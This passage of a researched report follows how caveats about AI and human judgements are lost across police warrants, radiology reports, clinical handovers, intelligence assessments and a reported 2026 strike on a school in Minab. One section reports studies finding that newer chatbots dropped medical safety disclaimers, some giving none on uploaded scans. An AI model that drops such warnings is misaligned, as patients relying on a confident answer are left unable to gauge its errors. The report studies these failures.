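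When a defendant asks a US court to dismiss a suit this early, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Meredith therefore did not find that Kilmer had relied on the software alone or had misled anyone. Kilmer can still contest those facts and raise immunity again once there is evidence. A district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, including the Florida court hearing Dillon's case, though they may find the reasoning persuasive.

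In the ruling, Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective, Kilmer, had "painted a full picture of how he arrived at the conclusion" about Osorio. This reflects a test that US courts use when an officer has knowingly or recklessly omitted facts from a warrant application. The court adds the missing facts and asks whether the corrected application would still show probable cause. If it would, the omission makes no legal difference.

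Dillon's lawyers rely on the same test. They argue that no reasonable magistrate would have approved his arrest after reading about the poor image, the plate search, his denial and the 300-mile distance. His case also shows why admitting that they used facial recognition would not be enough for police. The Florida judge knew that they had used it, but was also given a number that made the result look stronger than it was.

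The Kentucky ruling concerns a match that, according to Osorio, no other evidence supported. It does not settle what a court should do when the police also have a lineup built around the match. The ACLU (2024) had already argued, in a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, a Detroit woman, that a witness identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. Detroit and Indiana have adopted that view in rules that prohibit arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup.

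## What happens to AI scores and warnings when a patient's case is passed on?

The detectives in the arrest cases received a name from a search that someone else had run. In a hospital, the first person to read an AI result on a scan is usually a radiologist, who can see the same image and overrule the software. The result then passes to doctors who may never look at the image. No study seems to have followed an AI score or warning past the radiologist, so the evidence covers only single steps or handovers without AI.

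### One finding in five documents

In this invented case, a man is in hospital with pneumonia, and AI software checks his chest X-ray.

| Document | What it contains about the finding |
|---|---|
| AI display | A box around a spot on the right lung; an abnormality score of 60% |
| Radiology report, main text | "8 mm opacity, possibly a nodule, also marked by AI software. Image quality limited." |
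| Radiology report, conclusion | "Possible nodule. CT scan advised." |
| Discharge summary | "X-ray showed a lung nodule. Family doctor to arrange CT." |
| Letter to the patient | "You have a nodule on your lung and need another scan." |

The score disappeared first, then the mention of AI and the note about the image, and finally the word "possible". The advice to have a CT scan reached everyone who needed it. As long as the scan takes place, losing the caveats may cause the patient little more than some worry. The caveats matter more if the family doctor has to decide how urgently to book the scan.

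The display in this example resembles one in *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI readings of chest X-rays. In that study, the software marked one abnormality in the lung and another in the aorta, gave the whole image a single score of 60%, and wrote a short report. A radiologist cannot tell from that score which finding is more doubtful.

The software's known limits normally appear in its labelling, which includes the user manual. US regulations for several types of scan-reading software require the labelling to describe the intended patients, summarise test results and warn of situations where the software may fail, such as when images are poor. Those rules don't require radiologists to repeat any of this in their reports. A federal rule adopted in 2024 similarly required developers to let users look up how predictive tools supplied with certified medical-record software had been tested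 and what they should not be used for. The health department has since proposed dropping that requirement.

Most common detection tools show their findings in a separate window, and the radiologist has to add them to the report by hand, according to *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*. Some hospitals have automated this step. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a system that measures the liver and spleen on CT scans to screen for fatty liver, then fills the numbers into the radiologist's template. A caveat could be added the same way if the template had a field for it. But *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that not every hospital's image viewer can handle AI results in the standard structured formats. Some systems save the results as pictures instead, which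 makes the data harder for other software to use.

Even a caveat in the report may not reach the doctor who ordered the scan. McCoubrie (2026) writes in *The rules of actionable reporting*, a review of radiology reporting, that the conclusion is the only part busy clinicians are sure to read, particularly when the report is long. In the invented case, the note about image quality was in the main text, so the next doctor could miss it even though nobody had deleted it.

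Alerts can also cause whole reports to go unread, because doctors may stop opening results that the hospital hasn't flagged as urgent. McCoubrie notes that some of these are normal results from a test that is poor at detecting the suspected disease. The most important sentence in such a report is the caveat that the patient needs a different test, but no alert prompts the doctor to read it.

### When the radiologist leaves the AI result out

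Leaving an AI result out of a report is often right. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports for 650 scans from routine practice. The two agreed on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in only 104 cases (16%). A chest radiologist reviewed the mismatches and agreed with the original report in all but two. If the reviewer was right, copying the AI output into every report would have added hundreds of errors. The comparison doesn't show whether the original radiologists saw the AI findings and rejected them or never looked at them.

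The omission matters more when the software swayed the radiologist. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The first time, they had no AI. In the other three sessions, they saw results they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had invented these results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong.

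| Radiologists' error rate | Without AI | With a wrong AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan (8 healthy patients) | 51% | 81–86% |
| Missed a cancer (4 patients) | 3% | 21–33% |

The analysis included only five radiologists, and the X-rays of the healthy patients must have been hard to read, since half the readings were wrong even without AI. Still, the increases are large, and they mean that a radiologist who has seen the AI result is not giving an independent second opinion. If the radiologist reports that the software agreed, the next doctor may count one opinion twice. If the radiologist doesn't mention AI, the next doctor cannot know that it may have influenced the reading.

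Keeping AI results on file could make radiologists more likely to defer to the AI. When they believed the hospital would save the AI result in the patient's record, they went along with its false alarms 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the software feels legally safer if a disagreement would be on record. The difference is about two readings out of 40, in an experiment where no real patient was at risk. This justifies testing the effect properly before deciding how to store AI results, but it doesn't justify deleting them.

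### How likely is "possible"?

Radiologists usually express doubt in a phrase, such as "suggestive of" or "cannot exclude". Other doctors may not read these phrases as the radiologist meant them. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites one earlier study in which radiologists used such phrases inconsistently, and another that found poor agreement between radiologists and other doctors about how much certainty the phrases express. Agreement seems to be better for phrases that express high certainty, such as "represents", than for phrases that express doubt.

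Standard scales are meant to solve this, but readers need to know them. The scale Zafar and colleagues used puts "may represent" in the middle category and "may be" in the lowest, alongside "unlikely". Few doctors would guess that "may be a tumour" means a lower likelihood than "may represent a tumour".

A report's wording can affect whether a patient gets another scan. Zafar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Rosenkrantz that put the likelihood of follow-up imaging at 75% when a report read "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded", and at 2% when it read "benign cyst". If one in 100 such patients has a tumour, the first wording would lead to another scan for about 75 of them, with a three-in-four chance of including the patient with the tumour. The second would lead to two scans, and the tumour would almost certainly go unnoticed for now. Whether the extra scans are worthwhile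 depends on how likely a tumour is, and "not excluded" could mean a chance of 1% or 20%.

Radiologists are often advised to hedge less. McCoubrie reports that other doctors find long and complex reports less reliable, possibly because they suspect the radiologist of hiding something. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists wants every report that describes an abnormality to offer a likely diagnosis. The diagnosis can be tentative, or a list of possibilities, but the report should not describe a shadow and leave the reader to guess what it is. A report can express real doubt usefully by naming the alternative diagnosis and the test that would settle the matter.

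Training radiologists to sound more decisive can also lead them to leave out doubts they still have. At a hospital in Karachi, Zafar and colleagues counted 82 phrases expressing some degree of certainty in 40 reports. After two teaching sessions, they counted 57 in 50 reports, so the average fell from about 2.1 per report to 1.1. The share of phrases expressing high certainty rose from 28% to 46%. Zafar and colleagues call this an improvement, but they did not check whether the diagnoses were right, and the patients were different each time. If the radiologists were as unsure as before, the training removed their caveats before the reports reached anyone else.

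They also argue that vague reports lead to unnecessary scans, and cite a study in which children with uncertain ultrasound reports were more likely to have a CT scan afterwards. This is weak evidence that vague wording caused the scans, because an unclear ultrasound can be a good reason for another scan however the radiologist describes it.

### Doubt at the end of a shift

Hospital doctors also pass on recorded results in conversation at each change of shift. Dutra, Monteiro and colleagues (2018) questioned senior doctors straight after 44 handovers from the day shift to the night shift in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The night doctors correctly identified 53% of the patients' diagnoses and 40% of the goals for the night. If the next doctor doesn't take in the diagnosis, any doubt about it is probably lost too. Dutra and colleagues concluded that the doctors had particular trouble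 recognising which diagnoses were uncertain, but the study mainly measured how well they identified the diagnoses and goals.

The losses may have mattered less than those figures suggest, because the day doctors, who knew the patients better, were not significantly more accurate at predicting what would go wrong overnight. When either group expected a problem, it happened less than a fifth of the time. Dutra and colleagues therefore warn against adding more guidance to handovers than the listener can absorb.

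A series of German studies examined how people express doubt. In *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* (2022), Gärtner, Prediger and colleagues recorded 87 final-year medical students as each handed over three patients, played by actors, to another student. They counted 1,879 expressions that weakened a piece of information, such as "maybe", and 1,505 that strengthened it, such as "nothing" in "nothing else conspicuous". Each handover contained an average of about seven weakening expressions and six strengthening ones.

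For all six patients, weakening words made up between 53% and 57% of the weakening and strengthening words that students used. Students used 434 weakening words for an angry man with severe abdominal pain, whose case was hard to solve, and 192 for a woman with a twisted ovarian cyst, one of the two patients they most often diagnosed correctly. But they also used about twice as many strengthening words for the man, so they may just have talked more about difficult patients. A listener who weighed "maybe" against "definitely" would have had trouble telling the hard cases from the easy ones.

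Individual phrases can be ambiguous too. *Implicit expression of uncertainty*, an earlier study by Gärtner, Berberat and colleagues (2020), includes a student's suggestion that "of course one could maybe order" liver tests, which contains both kinds of expression. Another student said that "one could think about consulting a dermatologist", which might be a sign of doubt or just a junior doctor's polite way of making a recommendation.

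Harendza, Bacher and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students*, re-examined the 2022 study's recordings to see where in the students' reasoning doubt appeared. Students mostly stated facts, such as test results, without qualification. They were more likely to weaken than to strengthen their conclusions about what a finding meant or what to do next. Doubt is reasonable there, but the next doctor has to act on those conclusions. Harendza and colleagues think students often hide their uncertainty because medical training rewards correct answers and can treat doubt as incompetence. None of these studies measured what the listeners understood.

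A handover form can include a field for how certain the diagnosis is. The American Thoracic Society's *ICU to Ward Transfer Summary* (2024) is a template for moving patients from intensive care to an ordinary ward. The doctor writes down the working diagnosis and the alternatives, then chooses between a high degree of certainty, some uncertainty and marked uncertainty. These grades are coarse, but a doctor who ticks the first box explicitly claims to be confident in the diagnosis. When a doctor mentions no doubt in conversation, the listener can't tell whether the doctor is sure or forgot to mention it.

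Moving a patient out of intensive care is risky. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cites a survey in which 87% of trainee doctors remembered at least one case where poor communication at this point had harmed a patient. Cornell, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up a diagnostic pause at the ICU-to-ward transition*, interviewed intensive care doctors at ten academic hospitals about using the template, called ICU-PAUSE. The doctors saw the pause to consider uncertainty as a key benefit, and expected workflow and hospital culture to be among the main obstacles. Interviews with the doctors sending the patients cannot show whether ward doctors read the certainty grade, or whether anyone copies it into the discharge summary weeks later.

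*Toward Safer Diagnoses* (Yen, Epling and colleagues, 2026), a review of diagnostic errors, describes clinicians reporting a test result aloud differently from how it appears in the record. AI now drafts some of those records, and in the medical summary tests described earlier, language models often stated an uncertain diagnosis as definite. Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors restore the uncertainty before signing an AI-drafted note, or how far the error spreads when a colleague copies the note into the next one.

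### What patients learn about the AI

Patients can increasingly read their own radiology reports, so some will see caveats that their doctor skipped. But they may struggle to use them. McCoubrie cites feedback from patients who found reports too long and the language unclear or technical.

McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 people who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at a hospital in Alabama. About 90% wanted to know if AI had been used on their images, and 91% wanted to know its result. When asked what standard care should be, 89% chose the option in which the doctor gives them the AI result and explains any disagreement with it.

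Patients' answers were less clear when they were asked how a doctor who disagreed with the AI should proceed, and 40% chose an option in which the doctor does not directly tell the patient the AI result. Two-thirds also said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine. McGhee and colleagues conclude that current practice falls short of what patients want. That may be true, but they surveyed preferences and did not measure what hospitals disclose.

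Prostate patients gave similar answers in the questionnaire in *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, where 110 of 130 wanted the biopsy record to include all the details of the AI output. Patients in longer interviews and group discussions were more divided. One patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared AI to a plumber's tools, which a customer has no need to ask about. Another wanted to be told because the doctor's opinion would have been "influenced by artificial intelligence". The experiment with fake AI results supports the second patient and weakens the comparison to tools, because AI can change a doctor's opinion of what is wrong.

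Radiologists also disagree about whether to tell patients that AI was used. Of the 18 interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, ten thought patients should be informed and able to consent, while five saw no need to disclose AI use if a radiologist had reviewed the result. There is little official guidance. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a 2025 experiment, notes that health systems have no template for reporting AI use to patients.

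When clinics and hospitals in California use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health, a law in effect since January 2025 requires them to include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice is not required if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law would not apply to the AI finding in the invented case, because the software marked an image for a radiologist and did not write to the patient. Even if AI had drafted the final letter, a doctor's review would have removed the need for a notice.

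Under the exemption, human review can replace a provenance label. That is reasonable if the reviewer checks the message against the patient's record, but the patient cannot tell whether the reviewer did so or only glanced at the message.

When hospitals disclose AI use, patients seem to prefer a short notice. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, the favourite version stated that a doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". A notice this short is easy to keep when the message is passed on, but "automated tools" could also describe simpler software, such as a spellchecker. The study found that disclosure did not greatly reduce patients' satisfaction, so hospitals have little reason to use vague wording.

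### Warnings that chatbots no longer give

Many patients take their questions or scans directly to a chatbot instead of going to a hospital. No radiologist reviews the answer, so any caveat has to come from the chatbot.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 with 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. It looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers to the written questions that included such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to an average of 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

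The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about drug safety. The trend also varied by company, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, gave disclaimers in 57% of its answers. The researchers tested all the models in early 2025 through the interface for software developers, so they would not have seen a warning displayed permanently on a chatbot's website.

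Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure appears to leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash. In their own results, that model gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. Averaging all four 2025 models, including Gemini, gives about 10%. The decline is clearer across three successive 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave disclaimers in 11.7%, 1.7% and then 0% of answers about mammograms.

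More accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers on images. Sharma and colleagues don't think greater accuracy justifies fewer warnings, because even an accurate model makes mistakes, and those mistakes are harder to notice in a confident answer without a warning.

Their definition left out advice to see a doctor, which makes a big difference. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms and counted both disclaimers and such advice. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the person to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' tests, explicitly or urgently referred people to a doctor in 89% of its answers here.

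Two other studies also found more disclaimers than Sharma and colleagues did. The table shows how much the results depend on what the researchers counted and what they asked.

| Study | What counted | Written questions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Statement that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified | 1% | About 10%, including Gemini |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to consult a professional | 97% | Not tested |
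| *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, on back pain | Health disclaimer | 83% | 28% |
| *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, on children's hip X-rays | Statement that the model cannot give formal medical advice or a diagnosis | Not tested | 60–97%, depending on the model |

The back pain study is the most worrying for people who upload scans. It included newer models, such as ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which gave a disclaimer with every written answer but with none of their answers about images. However, the study had only five image questions, and the high disclaimer rates for hip X-rays show that chatbots do not always drop the warning when given a scan.

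Advice to see a doctor is probably more useful than a statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor. It gives the patient something to do, and Reis and colleagues found that all four models made the advice stronger when the symptoms were more urgent. But the patient can't learn from either caveat how likely this particular answer is to be wrong.

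## Do caveats reach the people who act on intelligence?

Intelligence analysts in Britain and the United States must tell readers how likely a judgement is to be right, and their rules are more detailed than those of the police forces and hospitals described above. Most of these rules were written after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American estimate of Iraq's weapons had lost many of its caveats by the time the public read it.

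### Likely, but on what evidence?

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out two ways British analysts describe the uncertainty in a key judgement. One is the Probability Yardstick, a list of phrases that each stand for a range of probabilities. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives American analysts a similar scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

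| UK phrase | Probability | US phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
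| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The UK figures are approximate, with gaps between the ranges. The British guidance recommends words over numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is.

In the retelling chains, words changed more than numbers did. Defining the words on a fixed scale should help, but only if the writer and the reader use the same scale. An American analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 43% should call it "unlikely". A British reader who knows only the Yardstick would take the same word to mean 25% to 35%, and a British analyst would have called a 43% chance a "realistic possibility".

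The other British measure is analytical confidence, a rating of how sound and stable the basis for a judgement is. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering what information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also briefly state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

An invented example shows why likelihood alone is not enough. An analyst thinks that country A will test a missile this month, and nearly all the evidence comes from one informant. If he is honest, the chance of a test is 90%. If he is making it up, it is 15%. The analyst thinks there are two chances in three that he is honest:

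2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15% = 65%

A test is therefore "likely" on the Yardstick, but the analyst's confidence is low. If the informant turns out to be a fraud, the estimate drops to 15%, or "highly unlikely".

The chance of a test by country B is also 65%, but for a different reason. Satellites have monitored its launch site for 100 months and recorded tests in 65 of them. Another month without a test would lower the figure only to about 64%. This judgement is also "likely", with high confidence.

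A minister who sees only the word "likely" would treat the two countries alike. But it would be worth delaying a response to country A for a day to check on the informant, whereas the same delay would reveal little about country B.

Directive 203 uses the same two measures. It also requires American analysts to explain what makes a judgement uncertain, how far it depends on assumptions, and what new information would change it. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

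One of the directive's aims is that the reader should receive the message the analyst meant to send, which is close to the full sense of survival used here. But the directive covers the intelligence agencies' own analysis, and does not bind an aide elsewhere in government who shortens a ten-page assessment to a paragraph.

### Do readers understand the confidence rating?

In a paper written in 2019, researchers at the US government's National Intelligence University (2024) questioned whether confidence levels work at all. Most agencies had agreed on the labels high, moderate and low, but not on the criteria for choosing between them. Senior readers' complaints about confusing statements had led to the rule about separate sentences, but the confusion continued.

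Part of the problem is that probability and confidence overlap. In the paper's examples, an analyst can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia. But it makes no sense to judge with low confidence that an invasion is "almost certain", because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

The researchers also noticed an apparent habit of rating most products "moderate". A rating that hardly ever varies, like the standard warning on a face search result, does little to help readers distinguish more reliable results from less reliable ones.

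Norwegian officers had similar complaints. For the 2019 study *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior users of military intelligence, most of them generals or admirals, and spoke to eight analysts. Most of the officers preferred likelihoods in words. Many felt they could not see what a confidence rating was based on. Several thought analysts gave them plenty of facts but hesitated to make predictions.

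All the officers wanted to know whether further work could reduce the uncertainty enough to change their decision. In the missile example, this would help them decide whether to wait a day. They can't tell from the label "low confidence" whether further work would help, but they could from the short statement that British analysts attach to the rating. The researchers chose a small sample by hand, so the findings can't show how common these views are. But they suggest that a confidence rating can reach a senior reader intact and still be hard to use.

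### One estimate in three versions

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Congress was about to vote on authorising war. After the invasion, American forces searched for the weapons without success.

The estimate existed in three versions: a long classified text, the "key judgments" at the front of that text, and a white paper for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), which drew on interviews with more than 200 people, compared the three versions, so readers can follow the caveats from one to the next.

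Some caveats disappeared between the long text and the key judgments. The summary stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that the long text had caveats on this point, and that it would have been more accurate to write "we assess that Baghdad has" them. A State Department analyst blamed the agencies' rush to finish in about three weeks a job that normally takes months. With more time, he said, the summary could have better reflected "what was in the back of the book". He thought this mattered because many people read only the summary.

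Gompert and colleagues (2014), at the research institute RAND, reached a similar conclusion in a study that Graeber and colleagues quote. The estimate had "contained several qualifiers that were dropped" from its summary, and people treated its conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

More caveats disappeared between the key judgments and the white paper.

| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public white paper |
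|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq is again making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX | Iraq is again making chemical agents, "probably including" those four |
| Biological agents | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some and could use them "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
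| Hidden weapons work | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of it | "Baghdad hides large portions" of it |
| A small drone | Probably for spreading biological agents, though the Air Force disagreed | "Most analysts" think it is probably for that purpose |

The committee's vice-chairman, Jay Rockefeller, was nearly right to say that the changes all pointed towards a more dangerous Iraq. The white paper did add one "probably", about which chemical agents Iraq was making. But it changed the far more important claim, that Iraq was making any at all, from an assessment to a statement of fact.

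The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, made its own comparison and concluded that the intelligence agencies appeared to have misrepresented their own intelligence. The CIA released the white paper a week before Congress voted.

### Why "we judge" disappeared

The official in charge of the white paper told the committee that he had instructed his staff to avoid the word "we" because he did not know whether the paper would name an author. If it came out simply as a US government document, readers would not know who "we" were. He described the change as purely stylistic and thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was an assessment.

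The expressions of doubt could have stayed even with "we" removed. The committee found that a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once but kept phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

Officials also withhold some caveats from the public because an adversary could use them. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, and the agencies disagreed about whether the tubes were for enriching uranium or for ordinary rockets. Officials told the committee that they do not describe disputes between agencies in public documents. If Iraq learned that some American experts believed the rocket explanation, it could use that explanation as a cover story.

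As a result, the white paper attributed the uranium theory to "most intelligence specialists". Of the four agencies that analysed all the available evidence, two supported the theory and two did not. The classified estimate had arrived at "most agencies" by also counting two supporters that mainly collect intelligence. One of the two dissenters was the Department of Energy, where the government's nuclear experts worked, and the white paper did not mention its disagreement.

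The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* cites a committee aide who said that neither the CIA director nor the official who oversaw the estimate could tell the senators who had added the words about the American homeland.

### Would the caveats have been enough?

Restoring every lost caveat would have given the white paper's readers a more honest account of the estimate, but the estimate would still have been wrong. The committee concluded that most of the major key judgments were overstated or unsupported even in the classified version. Several analysts said that more time would have improved the wording but not changed their conclusions.

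"We judge" is also a weak caveat. It marks a statement as an opinion but doesn't indicate whether the chance of its being true is 60% or 95%. A statement of analytical confidence might have been more useful. For example, most of the reports that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one human source, whom American intelligence officers had never been able to question directly. The analyst in the missile example also relied on one informant. The 2002 estimate did include some confidence levels, but National Intelligence University researchers found that it defined them poorly.

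One caveat in the estimate even made Iraq seem more dangerous. The analysts warned that they were probably "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's weapons work because Iraq was hiding the rest. They did not add that they might be seeing so little because Iraq was doing little weapons work. The evidence could not distinguish between these explanations, so a fair statement of the uncertainty would have included both.

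In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring checks on whether intelligence products properly express their uncertainties, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. Britain's 2004 inquiry, the Butler Review, found that important British judgements about Iraq had not reflected the limits of the evidence. The government responded by creating the office that now maintains the Probability Yardstick.

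### When some of the evidence comes from AI

Those reforms were designed for human analysts. In 2023 Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the government, and GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, asked the Alan Turing Institute how the rules should work when AI has produced some of the evidence. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed an invented threat to an election, using made-up results from a plausible AI system.

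The officials questioned the AI results much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. None of them was comfortable relying on a system whose reasoning nobody could follow, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would have used the results to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision, which is much the same as the police rule that a face match is only an investigative lead.

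Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the system. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One official said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

These officials knew that researchers were watching and that the exercise was about AI, and either could have made them more cautious than usual. No second group received the same findings from a human source, so the exercise cannot show how much of the caution was due to AI. It also did not test whether the extra questions led to better decisions. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less reassurance as AI becomes familiar. That would be welcome if the systems had proved reliable, but people can also get used to a system that has not.

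### When to mention AI, and how much to explain

Participants generally thought a final assessment would rarely need to do more than mention that AI had been used. Hughes and colleagues would not require even that in every case. Mentioning AI could burden the reader for no benefit if an analyst used it only to help corroborate a source, but the reader has a stronger claim to know if the conclusion would not hold without the AI result. One participant warned that describing a tool in detail might lead readers to give it too much weight and neglect other evidence.

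The study leaves the exact threshold to future guidance. In the meantime it makes the analyst responsible for checking the system's error rates and allowing for them in the final judgement. Hughes and colleagues describe how this would work as a series of simplifications:

1. The analyst receives several technical measures, such as error rates and details of the training data.
2. The analyst reduces these to two: how accurate the system is, and how consistent it has been over time.
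3. The analyst combines those two into a single rating of "statistical confidence".
4. That rating helps determine the Yardstick phrase and the confidence statement that the decision-maker sees.

Consistency is treated separately because AI systems can perform worse as the world becomes less like their training data. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found this decline in 91% of cases.

This procedure is uncertainty absorption by design, and it has the usual drawback that readers lose information about why a result is uncertain. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time on average, but its accuracy swings widely from month to month, while another is right 80% of the time every month. An analyst might reasonably rate both as moderate. A reader who sees only that rating can't tell whether to ask how the system performed this month, as they should with the first, or to look for another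 source, as they should with the second.

Hughes and colleagues therefore propose presenting the information in layers. The main assessment would be clear to readers with no technical background, and anyone who wanted more could ask for an annex on the system's performance and limits. Before a decision that rested heavily on AI, officials could also attend a short expert briefing.

The 2002 estimate was also layered. Its caveats were in the long text, but many people read only the summary, and readers of the white paper could not see the rest, which was secret. An annex on request has the same weakness, since readers have to suspect a problem before they ask for the annex. In the exercise, the officials who knew least about AI were the least likely to do that. The optional briefing is a better safeguard for them, if they attend. The main text could also include a line such as "this judgement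 depends on an AI system with a short track record", which would give every reader a reason to open the annex.

### What the two governments have published since

In the UK government's April 2024 response, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the deputy prime minister promised to "carefully consider" the findings but did not commit to any of the recommendations.

The British guidance on uncertainty from March 2025 does not mention AI. Its confidence ratings take account of the quality of the information, so an analyst could lower a rating because an AI system was unreliable. But Hughes and colleagues had recommended standard wording for this and a threshold for telling the reader that AI was involved, and the guidance has neither.

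Directive 203 does not mention AI either. Amendments since 2015 have dealt with other matters, such as annual training for analysts. The directive's general rules still require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. That should cover an AI result, although each analyst or agency would have to decide what counts as an adequate description.

Both governments may have more specific, unpublished rules. Hughes and colleagues report that the British agencies already had detailed policies on using AI but had no agreed minimum technical standards for the systems.

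### The strike on a school in Minab

The Turing Institute study covered strategic decisions but not operational ones, such as which building to bomb. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

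Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if a person did approve the strike, that would not show what they knew about the age and quality of the intelligence.

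No public account seems to show at which handoff a particular caveat was lost. The reported causes fit several sequences of events. The date of the intelligence may have been missing from the target file, or it may have been there and nobody acted on it. The record may also have been wrong from the start, with no caveat attached. A warning that officials "ignored" presumably reached somebody, but it may never have reached the person who approved the strike.

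Outsiders cannot tell from the pace of the bombing how much time reviewers had to consider caveats, because they don't know how many people reviewed each target, or when. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would each have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have studied many of the targets before the war.

Investigators would need the target file as it stood at each stage, a record of what the system displayed, and the messages between the people involved to find out whether a caveat was lost. Those documents are not public. Secrecy also makes it impossible to say how often caveats survive in intelligence work generally. As with the wrongful arrests, failures are the most likely to become public.

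Even the Iraq record is incomplete. The Senate committee obtained more than 30,000 pages of documents beyond those the agencies first supplied, but the White House refused to release the president's daily intelligence briefings on Iraq's weapons. So the committee could trace the caveats as far as the public white paper, but could not find out which had reached the president.

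## Does a caveat change what the reader does once it arrives?

The Detroit detective in Robert Williams's case had a warning in bold capitals and still requested an arrest warrant. Experiments that compare decisions with and without a caveat can show whether such warnings usually fail, which a single case can't. Some researchers instead ask readers how much a caveat influenced them, which is easier but can give misleading results.

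### Asking readers about disclaimers

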